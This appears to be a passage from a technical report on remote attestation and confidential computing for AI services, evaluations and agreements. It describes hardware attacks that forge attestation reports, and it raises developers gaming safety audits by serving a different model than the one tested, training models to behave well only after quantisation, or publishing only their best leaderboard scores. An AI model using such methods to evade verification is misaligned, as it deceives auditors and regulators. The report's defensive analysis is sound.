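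Sardar and colleagues argue that the attack works without physical access, because a key can leak through a software bug or be guessable if it was generated from poor random numbers. Someone else may also have had the key from the start, if somebody outside the TEE created it and delivered it to the program.

A's procedure for the licence deal uses a nonce and a public key, as method 6 does. A also encrypts the price to that public key instead of relying on the connection, so M can read the price only if it has stolen the private key. An attacker able to read the key in B's TEE could perhaps have read the price there too, but a stolen key also decrypts other people's secrets, on any machine, until the program replaces it. The program should therefore make a new key for each deal and erase it afterwards. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), an engineering executive at the confidential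 computing vendor Anjuna, says the flaw lies in one way of tying reports to connections, not in the hardware. He recommends a similar order to A's, in which customers attest first and deliver secrets second. His company sells a product built that way, but he is right that nobody broke a chip here.

The entry has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with scores between 2.5 and 5.9 for several attacks on the TEE hardware and firmware, and with two physical attacks that got no entry. They conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because chip makers don't promise to protect against physical attacks, so a missing entry doesn't mean that the attack is harmless. Physical attacks may matter more than this one to a verifier whose counterpart owns the server.

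### Repairs and the search for a standard

The researchers first alerted a vendor in October 2025 and told the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI accepts the finding in *TLS and TEEs*, and the project published an advisory on 23 March, three days before the CVE entry. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) offers no complete workaround for the affected versions, but advises users to keep firmware current, check every field of the report, and, where possible, have both sides also present ordinary certificates.

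Cocos AI later changed its protocol, and Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the new design reaches level 2. In August the project published two more advisories, both scored 9.1. One of them is about the empty field mentioned above.

Others responded over the summer. Edgeless Systems acknowledged relay attacks on Contrast in July. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project was archived that month, and the draft IETF protocol was withdrawn a day later. In September, Privasys, a smaller vendor, abandoned attestation during the handshake and switched to reports created afterwards. According to Sardar and colleagues' analysis the same month, Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable. The title of a later revision by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) lists at least three further CVE entries.

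A common standard would spare each vendor from inventing its own method. The IETF has a working group for this, called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). According to Sardar (2026), the official who oversees the group asked for an exhaustive study of attestation during the handshake. The group is considering competing drafts. In one, attestation happens during the handshake and can be repeated later, while in another it happens only afterwards. Critics of the first design ask what the early report adds if a later one is needed anyway. Sardar and his co-authors want developers to switch urgently to the later report, but the IETF has not endorsed their individual draft.

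Even a report perfectly tied to the connection doesn't show whose machine sent it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they own, so that a client can refuse a chip in an attacker's possession. It argues that diverting a connection is dangerous only if the connection ends at a machine that somebody can physically attack. A simpler option is for A to have B write its server's chip identifier into the contract. That would exclude strangers' machines, but the listed machine would still be in B's building, where B could physically attack it.

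## Attestation in working AI systems

Apple, Meta and Google run services in which a phone sends private data to an AI model too large to run on the phone, and each company promises that its staff cannot read the data. The company is the prover and the user is the verifier, but the user will never look at a measurement, so the phone's software has to check it. If the company's servers do the checking instead, the user must trust the company's claim that the check succeeded.

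### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Its original servers use Apple's own chips rather than any of the five common TEEs. They run a cut-down operating system with no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, so administrators have no ordinary way to inspect a running server. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server deletes the user's data after sending the response, and each restart makes anything left on its data volume unreadable.

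The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public transparency log. Apple publishes the binary of every release, and researchers can run a slightly modified copy on a Mac. To run a version that kept users' messages, Apple would have to put that version in the log and later publish it, or tamper with the hardware.

However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the binary, so phones can trust a version for weeks before anyone outside Apple has examined it. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to work out the rest from machine code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers them rewards for finding flaws.

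The user has to trust Apple about the hardware. Apple designs the chips, issues the certificate for each server and runs the data centres, so a phone could not recognise a server that Apple had altered and then certified. As safeguards, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and checks the server again when it arrives, while an outside observer monitors the process. Ernst & Young examined the claims in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) about its controls over the provisioning system, but a user can't repeat any of these inspections.

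Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a few servers, so it tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose data to read. An independent company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user. The phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. If an attacker controlled 10 of 10,000 servers and each phone used 20 chosen at random, the attacker could decrypt at most about 2 per cent of requests and could not target a particular person. In the diversion attacks on attested TLS, by contrast, a single compromised machine could be enough to attack every user.

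### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run the service on Google's cloud, so another company now holds some of the machines. These servers use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Titan, Google's security chip. Google Cloud (2026) describes Titan as a hardware root of trust.

Apple's phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two added protections against false reports. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who stole an Intel attestation key would therefore still have to defeat the other vendor's root. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so a genuine chip in an outsider's laboratory should not appear in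 it.

Apple does not rely on TDX alone to keep Google's host software away from the data. It also treats that software as part of the trusted computing base, under the same rules on transparency and administrator access. Google Cloud says the host software is open source. Outsiders can therefore inspect more than most confidential computing services allow, but more software also has to be correct.

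Apple introduced the service as a preview and said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Its announcement therefore describes what the finished system should do, and preview users could not assume that every protection was already active. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

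### WhatsApp's and Google's services

WhatsApp's Private Processing also has the user's device check the attestation, using Cloudflare's log. The Trail of Bits audit and the later relay flaw showed that this check can pass even when the machine has loaded unmeasured data or the report comes from the wrong machine.

Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a system of the same name that provides suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones. Requests first pass through several servers protected by ordinary TEEs. The model runs on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in an environment whose security Google calls comparable to a typical TEE.

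The phone encrypts its data with a public key it already contains, and it never receives an attestation report. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key and decrypts data for a server only if the server presents a valid token. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Keystore, which in turn relies on Borg Prime to check the server.

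Consultants from NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing the service for Google. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), concludes that it protects users well against a rogue employee. Google as a whole could still read users' data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a false token to a server that copies everything. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD platform.

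Anderson and colleagues call this power unavoidable because Google makes the TPUs and could build a secret channel into them. They are right that a check on the phone would not remove it. But Google would have to alter and install physical chips to use a secret channel, whereas it could issue a false token by changing software on its own servers. If the phone checked the reports itself and accepted only published software, cheating would be harder and leave more evidence. Google already publishes hashes of the service's binaries, and in November 2025 it said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence too.

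| Service | Status | Who can inspect the software | Who checks the attestation | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers | Running | Anyone, mostly as binaries | The phone | Apple's chips and its certificates for them |
| Private Cloud Compute, Google's cloud | Preview in summer 2026 | Anyone, as binaries, once Apple publishes them | The phone | Apple's approval of the software, and that nobody has defeated both roots of trust |
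| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Running | Researchers whom Meta accepts | The app | AMD's chips, Cloudflare's log and Meta's secret model |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Running | In November 2025, outsiders had only hashes of the server binaries | Google's servers | Google as a whole |

Anthropic has so far published a design, in a white paper written with the security company Irregular. It describes how to run a model so that confidential computing protects both the users' data and the model's weights. The AI developer would also be a verifier in such a service, because it would want evidence about the cloud company's machine before sending its weights there. The published design does not give users of Anthropic's Claude models an attestation report to check.

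### Proof that a filter ran

These services use attestation to show what a server will not do with a user's data, but an operator can also use it to show that it took a particular step, such as running a safety filter. Jin and colleagues built a guardrail system that does this for a Telegram chatbot. A public program running in an AWS Nitro Enclave passes the bot's inputs, tool calls and replies through the filter. Amazon's attestation service signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the reply, so anyone can check that this program handled the reply.

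However, the filter model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside company's server, not inside the enclave. The program sent each text to that server and acted on the answer, and it used GPT-5.1, the model behind the bot, in the same way. The proof therefore shows that the program requested a safety judgement, but not which model gave it. Jin and colleagues suggest having the program check the outside server's certificate to confirm it has reached the genuine service. The user must still decide whether to trust that service.

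In the Telegram version, the signed data included the bot's reply but not the user's question. If a user asked whether to put all their savings into a new cryptocurrency and the bot answered "No", a dishonest operator could present the same signed "No" as the answer to a different question. The general design can include the question in the hash, and a verifier should require this.

The bot's private instructions are another risk, because the operator loads them after the hardware has measured the program. If they include code that can run commands inside the enclave, the operator might use that code to bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend accepting only text prompts at this stage.

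The server cost 19.2 US cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary server that could run the bot. It cost 18.5 times as much mainly because the enclave has to keep a whole small operating system in memory. That is still only about $140 a month, which a company giving financial advice could easily afford.

Jin and colleagues also tested Loki, a program that searches the web to check factual claims. It caught 81 per cent of the false answers, but 29 per cent of the answers it flagged as false were true. They warn developers not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety, because a bot could show that every reply had passed through Loki and still give false financial advice. They want researchers and users to agree on which filters are good enough, since attestation cannot settle that.

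### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Safety tests are harder to arrange because each side may have something to keep secret. If an evaluator sends its questions to a company's ordinary service, the company can read them, and they may end up in the training data of its next model. If the company hands over the weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. A TEE can receive the questions and the weights in encrypted form, run the test and release only the result.

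In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out a trusted execution environment (TEE) with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. They used a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Each side first supplied a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both sides then read and approved the code, the TEE ran it, and only the researcher received the result.

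*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing the test and agreeing on it, even though everyone was on the same call.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach its main goal of protecting two parties' confidential material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company might want to hide. Both sides relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the attestation, although they could have used another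 verifier.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions. Neither evaluator received the model's weights, and the system was meant to keep the questions and answers from Google.

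Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its code. A program in the TEE confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. A model's secret design is mostly a particular sequence of standard operations such as multiplication, so the evaluator can check the list without seeing the sequence.

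This did not fully work for Gemini because its software contained proprietary functions that Google's engineers could not replace in time. AVERI therefore accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. The TEE's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot reproduce its builds because the builds require secret signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

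Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE is trustworthy if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against the user. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model AVERI was examining. AVERI therefore had good protection against a careless employee or an accidental copy in a log, but much weaker protection against Google as an organisation. That may be enough for a benchmark, because leaks of test questions are often accidental. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A government testing a model with classified questions would have more to lose from a leak and should ask for stronger protection.

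Some auditors also need to look inside a model while it runs. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells computing inside TEEs, worked with a researcher from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a proposed system that lets an auditor record a model's internal signals or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. Those signals could reveal something about the weights, so the system limits and monitors everything that leaves the TEE. Tinfoil is describing its own product, but the example shows why the parties have to agree on the permitted outputs as well as the program.

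### From the tested model to the served model

Google's published procedure has no step that ties the tested weights to the model that the public uses. A company could submit a cautious model for the test and serve a different one afterwards, and the attestation report on the test would still be true. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that addresses this. (The similarly named *Attestable Audit* is a later work.) Their system has three steps:

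1. If the model is too large for the test machine, a TEE makes a smaller version by rounding the weights. It signs the hashes of both versions.
2. Another TEE receives the encrypted model, test code and questions. It runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, with a signed report that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. When a user sends a question, a TEE checks that it has loaded the model named in the log. It then signs the model's hash, the question, the reply and the test score together.

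The third step lets a user verify that a particular reply came from a model with a particular score. If the reply is harmful, the user can take the signed record to a regulator, and the company can't claim that another model wrote it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves. It ran Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, each rounded to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarising, and ToxicChat for harmful requests. For comparison, they ran a less heavily rounded version of the model on an ordinary GPU.

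| | Rounded model in the enclave | 16-bit model on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU, so a one-hour GPU test would take more than four days. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that ratio matches the $2.61 they measured on an ordinary CPU outside the enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU. Most of the difference arose because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured small losses on protected GPUs, which suggests that cost is no longer a serious obstacle.

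In the first step, the TEE proves that it made the small model by rounding the large one, and Schnabl and colleagues treat a test of the small model as a valid approximation of a test of the large one. But a dishonest developer might train a model that behaves well only after rounding, so the auditor should test the large model if that is the one users will receive. Protected GPUs now make this possible for many models.

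A true score can also mislead. The same model scored 58.9 per cent on MMLU on the GPU without examples, but Meta reported 66.7 per cent when each prompt included five worked examples, so the auditor has to fix the prompts and settings before the test. A developer might also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, as one AI company did with 27 versions on a public leaderboard, according to a study cited by Trask and colleagues. A log of every score would expose this, but the auditor must make sure the developer can't stop the TEE from publishing a bad one.

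The parties can run the same test on TEEs from several makers and let each reader choose which report to trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but it also makes secret weights or questions less safe, because breaking any one TEE could expose them. If each of three TEEs had an independent 1 per cent chance of being broken, the chance of a leak would be about 3 per cent. An auditor with public questions and an open model has little reason not to use all three, while a company with secret weights may prefer one.

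Even with all three steps in place, the developer can send some users to ordinary servers that run another model. Those users receive no signed record, and they won't notice unless their software expects one. An app could reject any reply without a valid record, much as Apple's phones refuse to send data to an unknown server. The app would protect only its own users, and someone other than the developer should control its updates.

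## Attacks by software on the counterpart's machine

B administers all the software on its server outside the TEE. It can replace the hypervisor, decide when the pricing program runs and pause it at any moment. If B owns the server, it can also replace the firmware on the motherboard. Makers of confidential virtual machines say their products protect against a host with these powers, but they exclude many side channels from that claim. Researchers have repeatedly defeated these protections without opening the server's case.

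Some software attacks leak a secret while the agreed program runs unaltered and the attestation report stays true. Others break integrity by letting B change the program's behavior or the report's contents. In the worst case, B gets a forged report, with a genuine signature over a false measurement. Either kind of attack can reveal A's reserve price to B. A treaty inspector keeps few secrets on the inspected machine, so forgeries are a greater threat to it than leaks.

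### Leaks through timing and caches

An attacker who extracts an attestation key can forge attestation reports. In August 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX. Processors save time by running some instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to run them. Intel's chips discarded any forbidden results but left traces in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. An attacker could reconstruct an enclave's data from these traces by timing later reads. The researchers extracted the key that Intel's own enclave used to sign reports. With it they could have signed a report for any program, even one running outside a TEE. Intel repaired the flaw with new microcode, the lowest-level code in a processor, and gave repaired chips new keys.

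Intel's newer TDX also leaks information about memory use. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a tool that lets the host record which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses, down to blocks of 64 bytes. Encryption hides the contents of those blocks, but the host can still tell which ones the program uses because the host manages memory and shares the cache with the virtual machine. The tool worked on all three generations of Intel server processors that the researchers tested.

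*TDXRay* (2026) describes how a host can read what people type to a language model by watching which blocks of memory the program touches. Before a model processes a prompt, the tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a large table and replaces it with a number. Each lookup touches particular blocks of memory, and a host that has the same tokenizer can work out in advance which ones. For example, if "sixty" touches blocks 12 and 40, and "million" touches blocks 7 and 93, a host that sees the program touch 12, 40, 7 and 93 knows that the prompt contains "sixty million". The paper reports that a single recording is enough to recover a prompt reliably. The tests used two open models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and included prompts with credit card details. A protected GPU does not prevent the attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU.

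If A tells its limit to a language-model agent on B's server, B might therefore learn the limit without tampering with the agent. The small pricing program is much safer because it accesses the same memory whatever the limits are, except when it chooses between a price and "no deal", and B learns that outcome anyway. The code that decrypts A's message must also access memory in a way that doesn't depend on secrets. In another test, Hornetz and colleagues recovered a secret key from an old implementation of the AES cipher that uses lookup tables.

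Intel's threat model excludes side channels of the kind TDXRay exploits, so Intel has not promised to fix them. The researchers informed Intel in November 2025, along with Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. They also wrote a tokenizer lookup for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and found the slowdown acceptable. A can insist on such a tokenizer when the firms agree on the program. Removing the leak from the hardware would require changing how Intel's caches label data.

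AMD takes a similar position on its own chips. Its *TDXRay* (2026) finds no new vulnerability in AMD products and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treats leaks through cache and bandwidth monitoring as outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. In the PowerHooK attack, researchers recovered parts of encryption keys from the processor's own power readings. AMD calls this another way to exploit known weaknesses.

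AMD does treat Skyfall, a leak made public in November 2026, as a vulnerability. According to *SKYFALL*, privileged software can recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in an AMD processor's cache. To find data quickly, the cache uses short tags calculated from memory addresses, and two addresses can have the same tag. An attacker can therefore get the processor to work briefly with the virtual machine's data, and infer the data from timing. The protections AMD issued against similar attacks in 2025 had gaps.

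The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They made the test easier by changing the machine's kernel to pause while the key was exposed, but they say a real attacker could reach that moment by running the machine one instruction at a time. Skyfall does not forge attestation reports. The danger for A is that B could read the private key that decrypts the reserve price.

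### StackWarp changes what the program does

A measurement identifies the agreed code, but A also relies on the processor to execute it correctly. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host could interfere with that execution on AMD processors.

With hyperthreading, one processor core runs two streams of instructions at the same time, and they share much of the core's machinery. The researchers found an undocumented setting that the host can change from one stream to shift the other's stack pointer. The stack pointer marks a program's place in the memory where it keeps temporary values and records where to continue after each subtask. If it is displaced, the program may use the wrong value or continue in the wrong place, even though its code and measurement remain correct.

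Zhang and colleagues tried this on four targets:

| What the attacker obtained | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| A private RSA signing key | 49 of 100 |
| A remote login without the password | 7 of 10 |
| Administrator rights from an ordinary account | 16 of 20 |
| Control of the operating system's kernel | 10 of 10 |

Failed attempts did not crash the virtual machine, so an attacker can try again. Each attempt on the RSA key took less than a tenth of a second and succeeded 49 per cent of the time, so ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 99.9 per cent of cases. The perfect score against the kernel is weaker evidence than it looks, because that test ran on a laptop processor that the paper lists as lacking AMD's protected virtual machines.

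The researchers found the underlying fault in every generation of AMD's Zen design from 1 to 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists only server chips from Zen 3 onwards as affected, probably because it concerns SEV-SNP, which earlier chips do not support. AMD rates the severity at only 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system, although the attack can defeat a password check inside a machine meant to resist its host.

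### Reports with a genuine signature and a false measurement

Fabricked, which became public in April 2026, lets B forge the report itself. AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon connected by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's firmware helps set up this network, because the board's manufacturer knows which devices are attached. AMD does not trust that firmware, so its Secure Processor has to make sure the settings are safe.

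*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that the Secure Processor did not check whether the firmware had locked the network's settings. The network also applied the routing rules for devices to the Secure Processor's memory traffic, instead of the rules for memory. When the Secure Processor set up SEV-SNP, these two faults together let a malicious host divert its writes to the table that records who owns each page of memory. The setup finished without an error, but the table was not in its safe starting state and the host could change it.

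Almost every other guarantee of SEV-SNP depends on the ownership table. The Secure Processor measures a virtual machine once, at launch, and keeps the result in encrypted memory. Only the table stops the host from overwriting that result. Without this protection, Schlüter and colleagues gave an altered virtual machine the measurement of an unaltered one, and the chip signed that measurement.

In the licence deal, A's software would find a valid signature, a certificate that AMD had not revoked, the right measurement and a fresh nonce. But the public key in the report would belong to B's doctored program. A would then encrypt its reserve price with that key and send it to the program.

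The host could also turn on debugging after A had checked that it was off, and then read and write the virtual machine's memory. In 1,006 trials, this took an average of two attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the attack as fully deterministic. The forged reports worked every time, so that description fits them better than the debugging attack, in which each attempt had a 50% chance of success.

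Before Fabricked, *RMPocalypse* (2025) had corrupted the ownership table on all three generations of processors that support SEV-SNP. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) instead made the Secure Processor work with out-of-date data, which let the host forge the protected record that holds a virtual machine's measurement. The attack succeeded every time on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor and required control of only the hypervisor.

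Mior, an attack published at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026, also misdirects the Secure Processor's traffic, sending it to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory (*Mior*, 2026). The researchers used a graphics card because they believe that the Secure Processor reads back what it has written, and the card could return the expected values. The setup then passed its own checks even though important protections were missing. The Hacker News reports that the team gained access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts and forged a report in a separate test. Mior is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked, so AMD's repair of Fabricked does not stop it. An optional feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor does not stop it either.

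Fabricked and Mior both require control of the motherboard's firmware. If B rents its server from a cloud company, the company restricts who can replace that firmware, so B probably can't use these attacks, although the company could. If B owns the server, it can choose a motherboard that accepts altered firmware, as the researchers did. Mior also requires a suitable device, such as a graphics card, and a server for large AI models usually has several.

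The main attacks of 2026 compare as follows:

| Attack | Affected chips | Access needed | Result in tests | Made public | Vendor's response and fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay (leak) | Intel Xeons with TDX; three generations tested | Hypervisor | One recording was enough to recover a prompt | May 2026 | Intel excludes side channels; developers can change the tokenizer |
| Skyfall (leak) | AMD EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key from a prepared test machine | November 2026 | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; AMD planned platform firmware for November |
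| StackWarp (altered execution) | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005, according to AMD | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | 49 to 100 per cent, depending on the target | 15 January 2026 | Microcode released on 14 July 2025; firmware packages between June and December 2025 |
| Fabricked (forged reports) | Tested on Zen 5; AMD also issued updates for Zen 3 and 4 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Forgery worked every time | April 2026 | AMD issued firmware updates |
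| Staleus (forged reports) | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | 100 per cent | June 2026 | AMD accepted the flaw as in scope and published a bulletin |
| Mior (forged reports) | Tested on Zen 5; researchers suspect Zen 3 and 4 | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a device such as a graphics card | 1,000 of 1,000 for memory access; forgery also worked | November 2026 | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; AMD planned platform firmware for December |

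### Recovery by firmware version

After learning of a flaw like StackWarp, AMD writes new microcode or firmware and sends it to server makers, who pass it on to operators. Once B has installed the update, its chip reports a higher version number, and A can raise the minimum version that its software accepts.

An AMD report contains separate version numbers for several components, so A has to know which component's minimum to raize. For StackWarp, it is the microcode's. AMD's bulletin sets the minimum at hexadecimal 51 for the standard version of its EPYC 9005 chips and 4E for the denser version, so a report with 4F would fail for the first and pass for the second. A's software therefore needs to look up the minimum for each chip model.

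The steps in this process can be months apart. Zhang and colleagues told AMD about StackWarp on 24 March 2025. AMD released the microcode on 14 July and the corresponding firmware package for the EPYC 9004 series on 15 December. The public bulletin appeared on 15 January 2026, and AMD added the version numbers for verifiers on 27 February. If A had waited for those numbers, it would have accepted vulnerable machines for 340 days after AMD learned of the flaw, including the 43 days after the bulletin appeared.

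Changing a setting can sometimes protect A before an update arrives. Zhang told The Hacker News that operators should consider turning off hyperthreading for virtual machines with high integrity requirements. AMD also has a feature that keeps a core's other thread idle while a protected virtual machine runs, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. The researchers could not test this feature because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

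New firmware does not restore trust if an attacker has extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. The attacker can then calculate the key for any firmware version, including the repaired one, so A would not detect a forgery by raising the minimum version it accepts. Researchers have demonstrated a software attack that extracts this secret from AMD's Milan (Zen 3) processors. A would have to refuse the whole generation or trust that nobody had attacked this particular chip.

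### How long a forged report could have passed

Suppose A and B had a long agreement, and A requested a report from B's Zen 5 server every day. A raised the minimum version it accepted on the day AMD published each security bulletin. Suppose also that B had discovered the flaws in these bulletins for itself, and that every bulletin came with a working fix.

| Date | Event | Forgeries A would still have accepted |
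|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2025 | Researchers tell AMD about Fabricked | Fabricked, Staleus and Mior |
| April 2026 | AMD publishes its Fabricked bulletin | Staleus and Mior |
| 9 June 2026 | AMD publishes a bulletin that matches Staleus, as Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) records | Mior |
| 13 November 2026 | The Hacker News reports on Mior | None of these three |

With Fabricked alone, B could have forged reports for at least 241 days after AMD knew about the flaw. By switching methods, B could have continued for 467 days, even though A did everything AMD advised. The Zen 5 processor the researchers tested went on sale on 10 October 2024. If Fabricked worked from that date, forged reports could have passed for even longer, almost 18 months, before the attack became public.

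Any time the contract allows B for updates would lengthen the period further. AMD's firmware for the Secure Processor was dated 12 August, but the platform firmware that server makers pass on to customers was not due until December. If A therefore gave B until January, a dishonest B would have about two more months.

The new minimum protects only secrets that A has not yet sent. A also can't identify forgeries among the old reports, because they look the same as true ones. A treaty inspector would have 467 days of reports and couldn't tell from them whether any were forged.

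### Will researchers run out of flaws?

Confidential virtual machines are fairly new, and researchers may be working through a limited number of design mistakes. The forgeries all exploit one part of AMD's design, the Secure Processor's access to memory. Schlüter and Shinde say that Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX or Arm's CCA, which do not use such a processor as their root of trust. Schlüter and colleagues proposed that AMD make the Secure Processor check the lock and make the network apply the memory rules to the Secure Processor's traffic. If AMD closed off every way to interfere with that traffic, it might end these forgeries.

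Researchers can also search for some kinds of flaw systematically. Zhang and colleagues found StackWarp by running a program that changed processor settings one after another and checked for effects inside a protected machine. The same search on an Intel processor with TDX sometimes crashed the system, but they found no way to alter the protected machine's state. A chip maker could run such a search before selling a processor.

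The other reading is that the trusted computing base is too large to secure. A server processor contains several kinds of processor, an internal network and many undocumented settings. The maker has to protect all of them from a host that legitimately configures much of the machine. Repairs have not stopped the attacks so far. Mior misdirected the same traffic after AMD had repaired Fabricked, and Skyfall exploited gaps in protections that were about a year old.

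The shorter list of attacks on Intel is weak evidence that its design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how Intel checks the same kind of network settings, but gave up because the mechanism is secret and undocumented. They chose AMD partly because it publishes more of its code. They do cite a review in which Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, considered malicious motherboard firmware under TDX and found no weakness. The team also complained about missing specifications and source code.

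The overlap between flaws found by independent teams could help decide between the two readings. If two teams each find ten flaws and five are the same, a rough estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. The public record doesn't allow this calculation because some of the same researchers in Zurich worked on RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, so those findings aren't independent. Chip makers could do it with their private records of who reported each flaw. If independent teams kept finding the same flaws, that would be better evidence of progress than a long list of repairs.

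The pessimistic reading fits the record better for now, at least for AMD. On every day from August 2025 to November 2026, a fully updated Zen 5 server had at least one flaw that somebody could have used to forge a report. But B still had to find one. Any competent engineer can try a published attack, often with working code, on a server with old firmware, but attacking a fully updated server takes original research. Few firms would pay for that to learn one reserve price, so A can accept the risk in the licence deal if it keeps its minimum firmware version current.

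The forging cost c in the earlier condition for honesty is mostly the cost of finding a flaw, which a state can spread over thousands of reports. Its intelligence service can employ as many specialists as the university teams that found these attacks, and it has no reason to tell AMD about the flaws it finds. In the earlier treaty example, where an undetected breach would do great harm, the chance of a false report had to be below 2 per cent. An inspector who relied on these processors alone could not justify a figure that low.

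## Attacks with physical access to the server

In most AI agreements, the prover owns the machine, so it has physical access. B can open the case of its own server, an AI company runs its own clusters, and a state that has signed a treaty controls every data centre on its territory. Intel and AMD designed their TEEs for a customer who rents a server in a guarded building, and neither company promises protection against someone who tampers with the hardware.

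Memory encryption stops a thief who pulls out the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. But *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vendors exclude attacks in which someone puts a device on the wires between processor and memory while the server runs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation for one such attack, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

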